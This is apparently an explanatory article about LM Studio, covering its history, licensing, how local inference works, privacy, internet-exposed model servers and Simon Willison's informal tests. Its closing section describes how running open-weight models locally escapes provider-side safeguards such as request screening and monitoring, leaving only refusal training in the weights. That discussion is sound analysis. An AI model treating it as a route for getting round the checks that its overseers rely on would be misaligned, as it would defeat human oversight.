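# LM Studio: running open-weight language models on a personal computer

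## What LM Studio is and how it spread

LM Studio is a free desktop program for running large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on a user's own computer. It works on macOS, Windows and Linux. Element Labs, a small New York company that publishes under the name LM Studio, first released it in 2023 and keeps its source code closed.

The user starts by searching for a model by name, such as "llama" or "gemma", and LM Studio looks for matching files on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. The user then downloads a file and loads it, which, according to LM Studio's documentation, means setting aside enough of the computer's memory to hold the model. Once the model is loaded, the user can chat with it in a window much like ChatGPT's. One model may appear several times in the search results under labels such as Q3_K_S or Q8. The Q stands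 for quantization, which means storing each of the model's numbers in fewer bits. This reduces the memory the model needs but somewhat lowers its quality. The company advises using a 4-bit version or higher if the computer can handle it, and recommends at least 16 GB of memory.

A language model's parameters, or weights, are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model outputs. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. OpenAI keeps the weights of the models behind ChatGPT on servers it controls, so LM Studio and similar programs can't run them.

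Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. By the company's rule of thumb, a token is about three-quarters of a word. The software uses the model's parameters and all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The parameters stay the same, so the model does not learn from its chats. Local inference runs on a machine the user controls, so no outside company processes the prompt.

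### From the LLaMA leak to the first release

In February 2023 Meta offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. Within days the weights were circulating as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Analytics India Magazine reported that users there also put together a step-by-step guide to running the model on a personal workstation.

In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software intended to run LLaMA on a MacBook by storing each parameter in 4 bits. Gerganov warned users that he had written it in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly", but it did work. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog on language models, tried it that month. His post *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* describes running the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on his laptop one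 night and the 13-billion version the next morning. He had expected to wait a few more years before he could run a model of that class on his own hardware. The post also lists harms he expected from the technology, including spam, automated romance scams and disinformation. Willison (2026) later credited Gerganov's release with making local models possible on consumer hardware.

Early llama.cpp was for people comfortable with a terminal. LM Studio put a graphical interface with a download button on top of it. *LM Studio* (2025), an independent blog essay, traces the idea to the leak. It cites a comment on the programmers' forum Hacker News in which the founder, Yagil Burowski, wrote that he had started LM Studio in that context, to make local models practical for ordinary users. This is a founder's informal recollection, but the timing fits it well.

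The company has given two dates for the first release. LM Studio (2025), which announced a change of licence, puts it in May 2023. LM Studio (2024), which announced version 0.3.0 in August 2024, says the program "first shipped in May 2024". The second date cannot be right, because the same announcement mentions lessons from "over a year of running local LLMs", and the program would then have been only three months old. Nor can both dates be right in the way the blog essay suggests, with early versions released in 2023 and the redesigned 0.3 line in 2024. The 0.3 line arrived in August, not May, and the sentence that gives the May 2024 date describes the original design, a dark theme with some Comic Sans lettering. The 2024 date is probably a typing error, and May 2023 is the date to use.

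### Later releases

LM Studio has always included a local server, which answers requests from other software in the format of OpenAI's interface. Much of what Element Labs added later was for programmers who wanted to build on that server. The company introduced a command-line tool, lms, on its LM Studio blog in May 2024, and developer kits for Python and TypeScript in March 2025. Version 0.3.0, released between those announcements, let ordinary users attach documents to a chat and ask questions about them. It also chose settings automatically to suit the user's hardware.

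Until 8 July 2025, LM Studio was free only for personal use, and companies had to request a commercial licence. Element Labs then dropped the requirement. It said people tried the program at home and wanted to use it at work, but had to either go through procurement or break the terms, so some teams didn't use it. Willison (2025) called the change "a notable policy change". The company, which then had nine employees and two summer interns, continued to charge large organisations for an Enterprise plan, with features such as control over which models their staff may run.

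In version 0.4.0, released in January 2026, LM Studio (2026) separated the core of the program from its graphical interface. The core, called llmster, can run by itself on a machine without a screen, including a rented server in a data centre.

The company moved onto phones at about the same time. According to AI Engineer's *Running Gemma 4 On-Device*, it announced in April 2026 that it had bought Locally AI, an app that runs small models on Apple devices, offline and without a login. The app's developer, Adrien Grondin, joined the company. MacStories' *App Debuts* describes a demonstration at Apple's developer conference in which Locally AI ran Kimi K2.6, a very large Chinese open-weight model, on hardware few people have at home, a cluster of Mac Studio computers with 2 terabytes of combined memory.

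In July 2026, LM Studio launched Bionic, a separate app for AI agents that can use models on the user's machine or in the company's cloud (LM Studio, 2026). Most of the visible development has since gone into Bionic. LM Studio's *Changelog* (2026) records ten Bionic releases between 19 September and 25 November, ending with version 1.2.3. The original app, which TechSpot lists at version 0.4.27, continues alongside Bionic, and the two can run together.

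### What is open and what is closed

LM Studio's desktop app is closed source, though newcomers sometimes assume otherwise because it runs open-weight models and much of the software inside it is open source. That software includes llama.cpp, which Element Labs did not write. The company has also published the source of its developer kits and of its engine for MLX, Apple's software for running models on Apple chips. Burowski gave the kits' licence as Apache 2.0 in 2024, while the blog essay gave it as MIT a year later; both allow almost any reuse.

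Yagil Burowski defended keeping LM Studio closed-source on Hacker News in August 2024. He argued that the company helped make openly available AI accessible to many people, and that a closed app protected "the business viability of the company". Some users have never liked this answer. When Bionic appeared, a commenter in minimaxir's Hacker News thread *LM Studio Bionic* pointed out that both apps were closed-source. The commenter argued that people choose local models mostly for privacy, and that an investor-backed app "might change anything in the next update". Another predicted that every such startup must end up selling cloud services, because only those can offer its investors large returns. Bionic's cloud option lends that prediction some support, though the original app still runs models locally for free.

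LM Studio is free, but its licence restricts how people may use it. Under the terms of 23 August 2026, LM Studio (2026) allows personal and internal business use. Users may not modify, reverse engineer or redistribute the app, or offer it to customers as a service. The company accepts no responsibility for the models. Each model comes under its own developer's licence, and users are responsible for complying with that licence and the law. Users must also follow an acceptable-use policy. The company reserves the right to investigate breaches of this policy but disclaims any duty to do so.

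### How much of the spread is LM Studio's doing

Model developers regard LM Studio as a way to reach users. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, Element Labs worked with OpenAI so that users could run them in LM Studio on launch day. That October, LM Studio also had launch-day support for gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that classify content according to a policy the user supplies. LM Studio had a dedicated release for Google's Gemma 3 in March 2025. Willison noted that when Google later published quantized versions of Gemma 3, it partnered with LM Studio, Ollama, MLX and llama.cpp.

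Its ready-made files may matter as much as the partnerships. Developers often publish a model in a format that llama.cpp cannot read, so somebody has to convert it to GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, and quantize it to fit on a laptop. Element Labs does this for many new models and posts the results on Hugging Face under the name lmstudio-community. Burowski has published a converted copy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his own page there. Any program that reads GGUF can use these files, so they also help people who don't use LM Studio.

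Hardware makers have promoted the program too. Jesse Clayton, writing for Nvidia in *LM Studio Accelerates LLM Performance With NVIDIA GeForce RTX GPUs*, called it "one of the most widely adopted tools for local LLM inference" but gave no adoption figures. He reported that joint engineering work had made one 8-billion-parameter model run about 27% faster on a recent graphics card. Nvidia's improvements went into llama.cpp, though, where other programs could use them too. Nvidia also publishes a setup guide that has owners of its hardware download one of Nvidia's own models through LM Studio. Dell's *LM Studio's LM Link* promotes using the program with a Dell workstation that can run 120-billion-parameter models. It also repeats a product manager's account that sign-ups for a new remote-access feature crashed LM Studio's servers on launch morning. Both companies gain when people buy more powerful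 computers to run models at home, so their praise is worth discounting.

Element Labs' own numbers are vague. In July 2025 it claimed "millions of downloads worldwide" and dozens of enterprise deployments. On its careers page, *Join us to make local AI accessible & useful*, it claims "millions of users around the world". Downloads don't measure the number of users, since one person may install the program on several machines and another may soon delete it.

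Ollama, LM Studio's closest rival, discloses more about its use. It is an open-source tool, also launched in 2023, that downloads and runs a model with a single typed command. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (2026) reported that more than 8.9 million developers a month were using it in July 2026. BetaKit's *Kitematic founders nab $65 million USD to help devs run AI models* gave what looks like the same figure, nearly nine million, as the total number of users since launch, with 100,000 more joining each week. These are very different measures, and both reports appeared as Ollama was announcing new investment. Ollama also sells cloud inference, so some of these users may be running models on its servers instead of their own machines. The figure is still the closest available measure of the field's size, and LM Studio has no comparable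 public figure.

Ollama and LM Studio also attract different users. SiliconANGLE describes Ollama as a component that developers build into scripts and servers, and LM Studio as the usual choice for exploring models through a graphical interface. *MIT Technology Review*, in an article that Willison quoted, suggested either one to readers who wanted to run a model on their laptop.

No public figures exist for how many people use LM Studio each month, how many models they download through it, its share of all local inference, or how many of its users would have managed without it. A commenter in Burowski's 2024 thread was puzzled that programs like LM Studio and Ollama existed, since anyone could go to Hugging Face and use other free tools. That is a fair point for an experienced programmer. If LM Studio has increased the number of people who run models at home, it has probably done so among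 those who would never have opened a terminal.

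## How LM Studio runs a model, and what "local" means

Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, has 27 billion parameters. At full size it is too big for most laptops, but a quantized copy fits on a high-end one. This makes it a useful example of how LM Studio runs a model, from download to answer.

### Choosing a file

A search for "gemma" brings up several files for each model, in different formats and sizes. For example, the catalogue entry for Qwen3 8B in LM Studio's documentation leads to one GGUF version and two MLX versions, one at 4 bits and one at 8. Users can also import a file they got elsewhere.

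A model's file format determines its inference engine, the software that does the computation. LM Studio uses llama.cpp for GGUF files on any system and MLX for MLX models on Apple chips. The app downloads its engines separately, so a user can update one without updating the whole program.

Developers usually publish a model with 16 bits for each parameter. To reduce this to 4 bits, quantization software divides the parameters into small blocks and calculates a scale for each block. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software replaces each parameter with the nearest of 16 levels. If the levels in a block are 0.1 apart, a parameter of 0.337 becomes 0.3. Models with billions of parameters lose fairly little quality from errors of this size, but quality tends to fall faster below 4 bits.

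Most people seem to settle on 4 bits. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of computers running Ollama and open to the internet, found that 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantizations on them, compared with 19% for 16-bit. The owners of those computers may not be typical, but LM Studio users face the same memory limits.

### Will it fit?

The memory that the parameters need is easy to work out:

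bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

For Gemma 3 27B this gives 54 GB at 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Google reports 14.1 GB for its 4-bit version. A small excess is normal, because the file also stores the scales, and some parts of a model may stay at higher precision. But when Willison ran the quantized model, he saw 15 to 22 GB in use, depending on the software.

Much of the rest is stored context. To compute the next token, a model draws on all the earlier tokens in the conversation. Each of its layers, the successive stages of the computation, produces two lists of numbers for every token. One is a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and the other is a value, which carries the information to pass on. Recomputing all of these for every new token would be very slow, so the engine keeps them in memory. The space they take is:

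bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the engine stores both a key and a value. Key-value heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. A model with 48 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 196,608 bytes, or about 0.2 MB, for each token. A context of 32,768 tokens, roughly 25,000 words, needs about 6.4 GB.

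Adding this to the 13.5 GB for the parameters gives just under 20 GB, which is within the range Willison saw. The formula shows why a 14 GB file can take up 20 GB or more of memory, but it doesn't reproduce his measurements, because the values are illustrative and aren't Gemma's. Gemma 3 saves space by storing only the most recent tokens in most of its layers, and programs differ in how much context they reserve in advance. A user can halve the stored context by halving the context length or by storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16. LM Studio offers the second option for models that run on llama.cpp.

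LM Studio can estimate how much memory a model will need before loading it. On the command line, `lms load --estimate-only` prints the expected graphics memory and total memory for a chosen context length. If the model fits, LM Studio copies its parameters from disk into memory. On Macs with Apple chips, the processor and graphics hardware share a single pool of memory. On a PC, a separate graphics card has its own faster but usually smaller memory. LM Studio can put part of the model there and the rest in main memory, though the model then runs more slowly.

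### From prompt to answer

Models are trained on conversations in a particular format, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends. LM Studio normally reads a template for this format from the model file and uses it to turn the chat into one long text. The engine processes the whole text, filling the stored context, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Settings control how it chooses each token. The catalogue entry for Qwen3 8B, for instance, limits the choice to the 20 most probable tokens. The answer ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of its turn.

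For every new token, the engine has to read all the parameters it uses from memory. On a personal computer this usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which gives a rough upper limit on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Suppose a laptop can read 400 GB per second from memory. Gemma 3 27B takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits, so the limit is 400 ÷ 13.5, or about 30 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. At 16 bits the limit would be about 7, even if the laptop had room for the model. The engine also has to read the stored context, so long chats slow down. With the 6.4 GB of context from the earlier example, the 4-bit limit falls to about 20.

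A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its parameters for each token. One with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion at a time still needs about 15 GB of memory at 4 bits, as much as an ordinary model of the same size, because any of the parameters may be needed for the next token. But the engine reads only 1.5 GB per token, so the limit on the same laptop is about 267 tokens per second, nine times the limit for Gemma 3 27B. Actual speeds are well below this, because other work takes up a larger share of the time when there is less to read. Even so, the model can feel quick on a laptop where an ordinary model of the same size is slow.

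Speculative decoding is another way around the limit. A small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together, so reading the main model's parameters once can yield more than one token. The main model accepts only tokens that match what it would have produced, so quality doesn't suffer. According to LM Studio's documentation, this works well when the answer is predictable, as with the quadratic formula, and less well for the opening of a story. The draft model also takes up memory, and a poor one can make generation slower.

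### The local server

Because LM Studio's local server uses the format of OpenAI's interface, a programmer can often switch a program written for OpenAI's models to a local one by changing the address and the model name. The usual address is port 1234 on the same machine, a port being a numbered channel for network connections. A request to the path `/v1/chat/completions` can be as short as this:

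```json
{
  "model": "qwen/qwen3-8b",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Name the longest river in France."}
  ]
}
```

The server runs the model and returns the answer in the same format as OpenAI's servers. A program may need specific values rather than a full sentence, so the programmer can attach a schema, which describes the fields the answer must have. For this question it might require a name and a length in kilometres. llama.cpp can enforce a schema by ruling out, at each step, any token that would break it. This is called structured output, and it guarantees the form of the answer, but the length of the river may still be wrong.

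Since version 0.3.17, LM Studio has also supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's computer or on someone else's. LM Studio gives the model a description of each tool. When the model produces a request to use one, LM Studio passes the request to the MCP server and adds the result to the conversation, then the model continues. The documentation's example is a Hugging Face server that lets a model search for models and datasets.

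Tools add risks that chat alone doesn't have. LM Studio warns users that some MCP servers can run any code, read local files and use the network connection, and tells them never to install one from a source they don't trust. It also warns that some MCP servers, designed for large hosted models such as Claude and ChatGPT, produce so much text that they overflow a local model's context.

In 2026 LM Studio also added an interface for requests in Anthropic's format. A programmer can use it to run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a local model in place of Claude. The user therefore can't tell from the agent's name which model is in use or where it is running.

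### Five meanings of "local"

People use "local" for several arrangements that differ in who can see a prompt. The last column of the table covers only people and companies, but a model may also refuse a request because of its training.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who can see the prompt | Who could log or refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline chat | The user's computer | Anyone with access to that computer | Whoever controls the computer |
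| Server on a home network | The computer running the server | Its owner, and possibly others on the network | The owner |
| LM Link | Another of the user's machines | Whoever controls that machine | Whoever controls that machine |
| Local model with an outside tool | The user's computer | The tool's operator, but only the part the model sends | The operator, for the tool request only |
| Bionic with a cloud model | Servers in LM Studio's cloud | Element Labs and its providers | Element Labs and its providers |

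Offline chat is local in the strictest sense. Chatting, asking questions about documents and running the server all work without an internet connection, so a user can disconnect the computer to be certain that no data leaves it. Disconnecting doesn't protect the chats from other people who use the computer. LM Studio saves conversations as JSON text files in a folder under the user's home directory, where an employer who manages the computer may be able to read them.

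When one computer runs the model for a household or an office, everyone else's prompts go to that computer. Its owner can display them as they arrive, along with the model's answers, using the command `lms log stream`. The sample request in LM Studio's documentation uses unencrypted HTTP, so someone able to intercept traffic on the network could also read the prompts. This may not matter to a family, but an employee whose office has a "local" model has reason to ask who runs it.

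LM Link lets a laptop, iPhone or iPad use a model on a more powerful machine that the user has elsewhere. If that machine is at home, no AI company runs the model. But the user can also rent a machine in a data centre, and then the hosting company controls the hardware. The prompt travels between the two machines, so its privacy also depends on how well the connection is encrypted.

When the model uses an outside tool, it still runs on the user's computer, but some of the conversation may leave the machine. If a user asks about a medical condition and the model searches the web, the search company receives the query, which may name the condition. The company can log or block the search, but it can't stop the model from answering without the results.

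Bionic, the agent app from July 2026, can run a model on the user's computer, reach one over LM Link or use one in what LM Studio calls its Secure Cloud. Using a cloud model isn't local inference, even if the model is open-weight. Cloud models also require an account, which the company uses for billing.

### What the privacy policy promises

LM Studio (2026) states in its desktop app's privacy policy, last updated on 19 October 2026, that when people run models locally, their messages, chat histories and documents never leave their system. The company, Element Labs, does receive some other information. When the app checks for updates, it sends its version, the operating system and the user's IP address. The company also receives anonymized search queries when people look for models, and uses them to see which models are popular. It says it does not track individuals.

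For cloud models and web search, the company promises "Zero Data Retention or substantially equivalent terms" from everyone who processes a request. They delete the prompt and the answer once the request is complete and don't use either for training. The policy doesn't name the providers, explain what would count as equivalent, or say whether anyone filters or refuses cloud requests. It counts web search as a cloud service, so someone running a local model in Bionic may still use the cloud.

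Users can check the local promise more easily than the cloud one. LM Studio is closed source, so outsiders can't read the code to see what it sends, but they can monitor the computer's network traffic or disconnect it. The cloud promise may well be true, but users have no comparable way to confirm that a company has deleted a prompt from its servers, so they have to trust it, as they do with other hosted AI services. The policy doesn't mention LM Link, and its assurance that messages stay on "your system" holds for LM Link only if the system includes both of the user's machines.

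### Servers left open to the internet

A mistake in the network settings can give strangers access to a local model. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but one setting makes it accept them from anywhere, and Ollama doesn't require a password. Anyone who finds such a server can use its models, add new ones or delete them.

For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the public internet for open Ollama servers almost every day for a year. They found 16,059 on the last day, 13 February 2026, and 152,137 different addresses over the year. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. SentinelLABS's total of 175,108 is also cumulative, covering 293 days, so neither of the larger figures is the number of servers open at any one time.

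Much higher counts may be too high. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reported 155,423 open Ollama servers as of 20 April 2025, but the daily scans found only 16,821 five days later, their peak for the year. The paper's figure came from FOFA, a search engine for devices on the internet, whose index probably still listed many servers that had gone offline.

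The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, according to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). That is about half the February count, but the two counts may have used different methods. On 54.8% of the servers, the model list showed signs of access by outsiders, such as models loaded from unfamiliar addresses. On 79%, it included at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner of such a server had signed in to Ollama on it, a stranger could use the owner's account through the server. Rapid7 didn't test how many owners had signed in.

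Broader counts include a lot of software that doesn't run models. Censys (2026), a company that scans the internet, said in a preview of its annual report that more than 294,000 addresses exposed one of 43 AI tools. The full report counted fewer, with 267,915 servers in July 2026, up 63% in nine months, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026). More than 40% of those servers ran n8n, a tool for automating office tasks.

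None of these counts includes a figure for LM Studio. It isn't among the 15 tools that Hou and colleagues searched for, and the Censys preview doesn't list all 43 of its tools. Hou and colleagues found 4,234 open llama.cpp servers, but they identified them by the title of llama.cpp's own web page, so the figure probably leaves out LM Studio servers that use the same engine. Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results to other programs, which have different default settings and passwords. LM Studio's server can accept requests from a network, and since January 2026 its core has been able to run on a rented machine, so its users could make the same mistake, but how often they do is unknown.

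## What Simon Willison's tests show about local models

Simon Willison has tested local models since March 2023, when he first ran LLaMA on his laptop. He co-created Django, a popular framework for building websites, and wrote LLM, a command-line tool for prompting language models. Willison (2026) has filed 23 posts under LM Studio's name, many of them about a model he had just tried.

Willison tests models informally. He downloads a quantized copy of a new model, usually to a Mac laptop, gives it a few of his usual tasks and publishes the output. The best-known task is the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG file describes a picture in text, as a list of shapes and coordinates, so a language model can write one. The model must place the wheels, pedals and beak without seeing the drawing. In 2025 he also repeatedly asked for a web page with a working version of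 the arcade game Space Invaders.

The table lists some of the models he ran on his own machines.

| Date | Model | File size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32.46 GB | Space Invaders went blank after a moment |
| August 2025 | XBai o4 | 24.81 GB | Space Invaders ran, but was probably unwinnable |
| August 2025 | Gemma 3 270M | 0.24 GB | Answered very basic questions, but couldn't draw |
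| April 2026 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 17.99 GB | Good pelican, after he fixed an error in the code |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20.9 GB | Better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7's |
| June 2026 | Ornith-1.0 35B | 20 GB | Found specific code in a software project |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer 30B | 18.16 GB | Jumbled pelican, but explored a software project to answer a question |
| August 2026 | Qwen 3.8 27B | 17 GB | Best local pelican so far; wrote and tested a useful script |

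Excluding the tiny Gemma 3 270M, every model file from 2026 is smaller than the two from 2025, yet the results are much better. The improvement therefore came from the models, not from using more memory.

### Broken games and a broken file

Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote a game in which a promising row of invaders advanced for a moment before the screen went black. Willison also tried the full-precision model on Qwen's website, and that game was unplayable too because everything moved too fast, so the 8-bit quantization of his local copy may not have caused the failure. The model doesn't use reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Willison suspected that reasoning might make a real difference to whether code from models of this size works the first time.

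Five days later he gave the same task to XBai o4, a reasoning model from MetaStone AI, a little-known Chinese company. It generated reasoning for more than ten minutes. This time the game ran, but the invaders never fired, and problems with the timing made him doubt that a player could win.

That August he also ran a more formal test, which OpenAI had published alongside its gpt-oss models. It consists of the 30 questions from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, with each question asked eight times. At its low reasoning setting, the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, took about three and a half hours in LM Studio on his MacBook Pro, or roughly 52 seconds per answer. The run shows that someone can complete a standard benchmark overnight through LM Studio's local server, but Willison's post about it doesn't include the model's score.

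Willison downloaded four sizes of Gemma 4 in April 2026, and three worked. The largest, a 31-billion-parameter model in a 19.89 GB file, answered every prompt with repeated rows of dashes. The same model drew a fairly good pelican when he used it through Google's servers, so the fault was in the file or the software running it. Anyone who tries a model on the day it comes out could easily mistake a conversion error for a flaw in the model itself.

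### From drawings to coding agents

Working as a coding agent is a harder test for a model than producing a drawing. The model has to search through files, run commands and use what it finds to decide on the next step, and one badly formed request can make the whole task fail. In June 2026 Willison connected Ornith-1.0 35B to Pi, a simple coding agent, and tested it on Datasette, one of his open-source projects. He asked it to find the code that decodes a particular cookie and the code that opens a particular dialog box, and it found both easily. Ornith also drew a pelican at 103 tokens per second, partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model.

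Qwen 3.8 27B, released two months later, impressed him more. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes running it in LM Studio on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory and on a DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer from Nvidia. He used Pi to ask the model how authentication works in Datasette, and called the answer "very solid". He then asked it for a script to convert the transcript into a readable format for publication. The model wrote and tested a script that did what he needed.

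By default, the model uses its highest reasoning setting, and its reasoning kept filling LM Studio's default context of 8,192 tokens before it finished an answer. After Willison raised the limit, it drew the best pelican he had seen from a local model, with the legs on both sides of the bicycle and the wings on the handlebars. This took 21 minutes and used 22,276 tokens for reasoning and 3,223 for the picture itself. When he asked for a circle, the model took several minutes and produced an elaborate animation.

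He recommends starting with reasoning set to low or off, but this can make the results worse. With reasoning off, the pelican drawing took just over two minutes, but the bicycle frame was the wrong shape and the feet missed the pedals. He also had the model write a web page that draws labelled boxes around objects in a photograph. The version it wrote with reasoning worked, while the one it wrote without reasoning put the boxes in the wrong places.

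Willison found the model slow even without long reasoning. In *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* (2026), he reports 15 to 30 tokens per second in LM Studio, compared with 74 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 184 for GPT-5.6 Luna, both hosted models. At Luna's speed, the pelican that took 21 minutes and 25,499 tokens would take a little over two minutes, and its tokens would cost about three cents at OpenAI's price that month. On the DGX Spark, the model ran about 72% faster when he used llama.cpp directly with a form of speculative decoding. He still concluded that only its speed kept him from using it every day.

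### Why he keeps them anyway

Willison also gave a half-joking reason for keeping local models when he told *MIT Technology Review* in July 2025 that he has a few open-weight models on a USB stick in case civilization collapses. He described them as "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". He later cited a comparison by another programmer, Evan Hahn, who found that the text of the whole English Wikipedia takes up 13.82 GB, less than the 15 GB of one popular local model. Wikipedia would be a more reliable source of facts, but it couldn't answer questions or write code.

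Control is a more practical reason to run a model locally. When a hosted model answers a sum, an outsider can't rule out that the company's software passed the numbers to a calculator. Willison (2026) repeated an experiment that Colin Frasier had run on GPT-4o more than two years earlier, asking the model to add two numbers and give the answer in words. Willison used Qwen 3.8 27B on the DGX Spark, where he knew exactly what was running. An OpenAI coding agent managed the run, which covered 30 pairs of numbers for each combination of lengths from 1 to 13 digits, or 5,070 sums in all.

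With reasoning off, the local model got 23.57% right. Frasier's results for GPT-4o average about 50%, so on this task a laptop-sized model from 2026 did worse than a hosted one from 2024. With reasoning on, the local model got 167 out of 169, though Willison tried only one pair for each combination in this run. The result fits what he saw with the pelicans and the web page. Small models now get much of their ability from reasoning, which also makes them slow on a home computer.

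Willison has called the Mac version of LM Studio "excellent". He also liked model.yaml, the LM Studio team's format for describing a model in a short text file, including where to download it and how much memory it needs. He had been considering something similar for his own LLM tool. He often uses LM Studio as a server for software he has written, such as a web page for chatting with Qwen 3.8. But when he tested Qwen3.6-27B in April 2026, he ran it directly in llama.cpp.

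### How much the tests can show

Most of these results come from one person trying a prompt once or twice. A model's output varies from run to run, so a single good pelican drawing may be luck. The coding tests are also few, but Willison knows Datasette's code well and can tell whether an answer about it is right.

His hardware is a bigger obstacle to reproducing his results. Few people have a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Nvidia sent him the DGX Spark as a preview unit, and he disclosed this, saying the company paid him nothing and had no say in his review. Qwen 3.8's 17 GB file won't fit in the 16 GB of memory that LM Studio recommends as a minimum. Willison considers 32 GB enough for models of about this size. Someone with 16 GB would need a smaller model, such as the 6.33 GB version of Gemma 4, which drew two wheels joined by what he called "a sort of grey surfboard".

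Willison also tests models by asking them to draw a pelican as an SVG, which he calls "probably the world's stupidest benchmark" in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026). In 2025 he found that models that drew better pelicans also tended to be better at other things, but by July 2026 he was losing faith in the connection. The test had become famous. Claude Opus 5.5 began its reasoning by calling the prompt "a classic test request", and Google has staff who work specifically on SVG. Willison now uses the pelicans mainly to compare reasoning settings within one family of models.

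In April 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B running on Willison's laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released the same day. Willison (2026) concluded from this, in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, that the drawing had stopped being a useful benchmark. In the same talk, he described laptop models as "a lot weaker than the frontier", though far better than he had expected.

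Georgi Gerganov's experience is a useful check because it comes from ordinary work. In June 2026, the creator of llama.cpp wrote that he had used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for a month and a half. He has an obvious interest in local models, but he claimed only that it was helpful for "small mundane tasks" in maintaining his software.

### How far behind the frontier?

Willison wrote in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8 27B would have competed with the best proprietary models of a year earlier, which puts the lag at about a year. This is an impression, but we can roughly check it against his account of coding agents. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) writes that hosted agents became reliable enough for daily work in November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Nine months later, Qwen 3.8 27B completed a couple of small agent tasks on his own hardware. If it had matched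 those models, the lag would have been at most nine months. Two small tasks can't show that it did, so a year or somewhat more seems a safer guess for coding.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models on a standard set of benchmarks, provides a more systematic comparison. As Willison reported, it gave Qwen 3.8 27B a score of 52 in August 2026, which is high for a model that fits on a laptop. GPT-5.6 Luna had the same score, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, scored only one point higher. Luna was OpenAI's small, cheap model, though, so matching it doesn't mean that Qwen matched the best models available.

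The score is probably also higher than people would get at home. Artificial Analysis lists Qwen 3.8 27B at the highest reasoning setting in an October chart of its testing costs. If the August score came from the same setting, it was measured with the model at its slowest, and Willison advises against running it that way. A user who turns reasoning down to get faster answers will probably get weaker results, and a 4-bit copy may do slightly worse still.

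The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than those that fit on a laptop. In October, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, had promised to release the model's weights. (The index appears to have changed scale since August, so these scores aren't comparable with Qwen's 52.) But K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, takes up 1.56 TB, about 90 times as much as the copy of Qwen 3.8 27B that Willison ran, so hardly anyone can run a model like that at home.

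Willison's talks that autumn show the same gap. In a summary of his September talk, the organiser credited local models with "frontier-level" results only in drawing, the skill Willison trusts least as a measure. In the written version of his November talk, Willison attributes all three of the year's turning points to hosted models and doesn't mention local models. By then he was using Claude Fable 5.2 to fix software problems he had put off for years.

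## Which safeguards survive on a user's own computer

AI companies protect their models in two ways. Built-in safeguards are in the weights, because the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Provider-side safeguards are what the company hosting a model does around it, such as filtering prompts, monitoring accounts, banning users and fixing problems after release. The argument that local tools defeat both has four premises:

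1. Running a model locally removes provider-side safeguards.
2. Built-in safeguards don't bind anyone who holds the weights.
3. A model without safeguards can do serious harm.
4. Programs that make local models easy to run add to the danger.

Only the last premise is about programs like LM Studio. The others would hold even without LM Studio, since people could still run open-weight models with llama.cpp or on rented servers.

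### Outside the provider's reach

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is unusually good at hacking. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the protections the company added: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring need software around the model, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the training. A provider can fix a hosted model for everyone at once, but those fixes don't reach copies already on users' disks.

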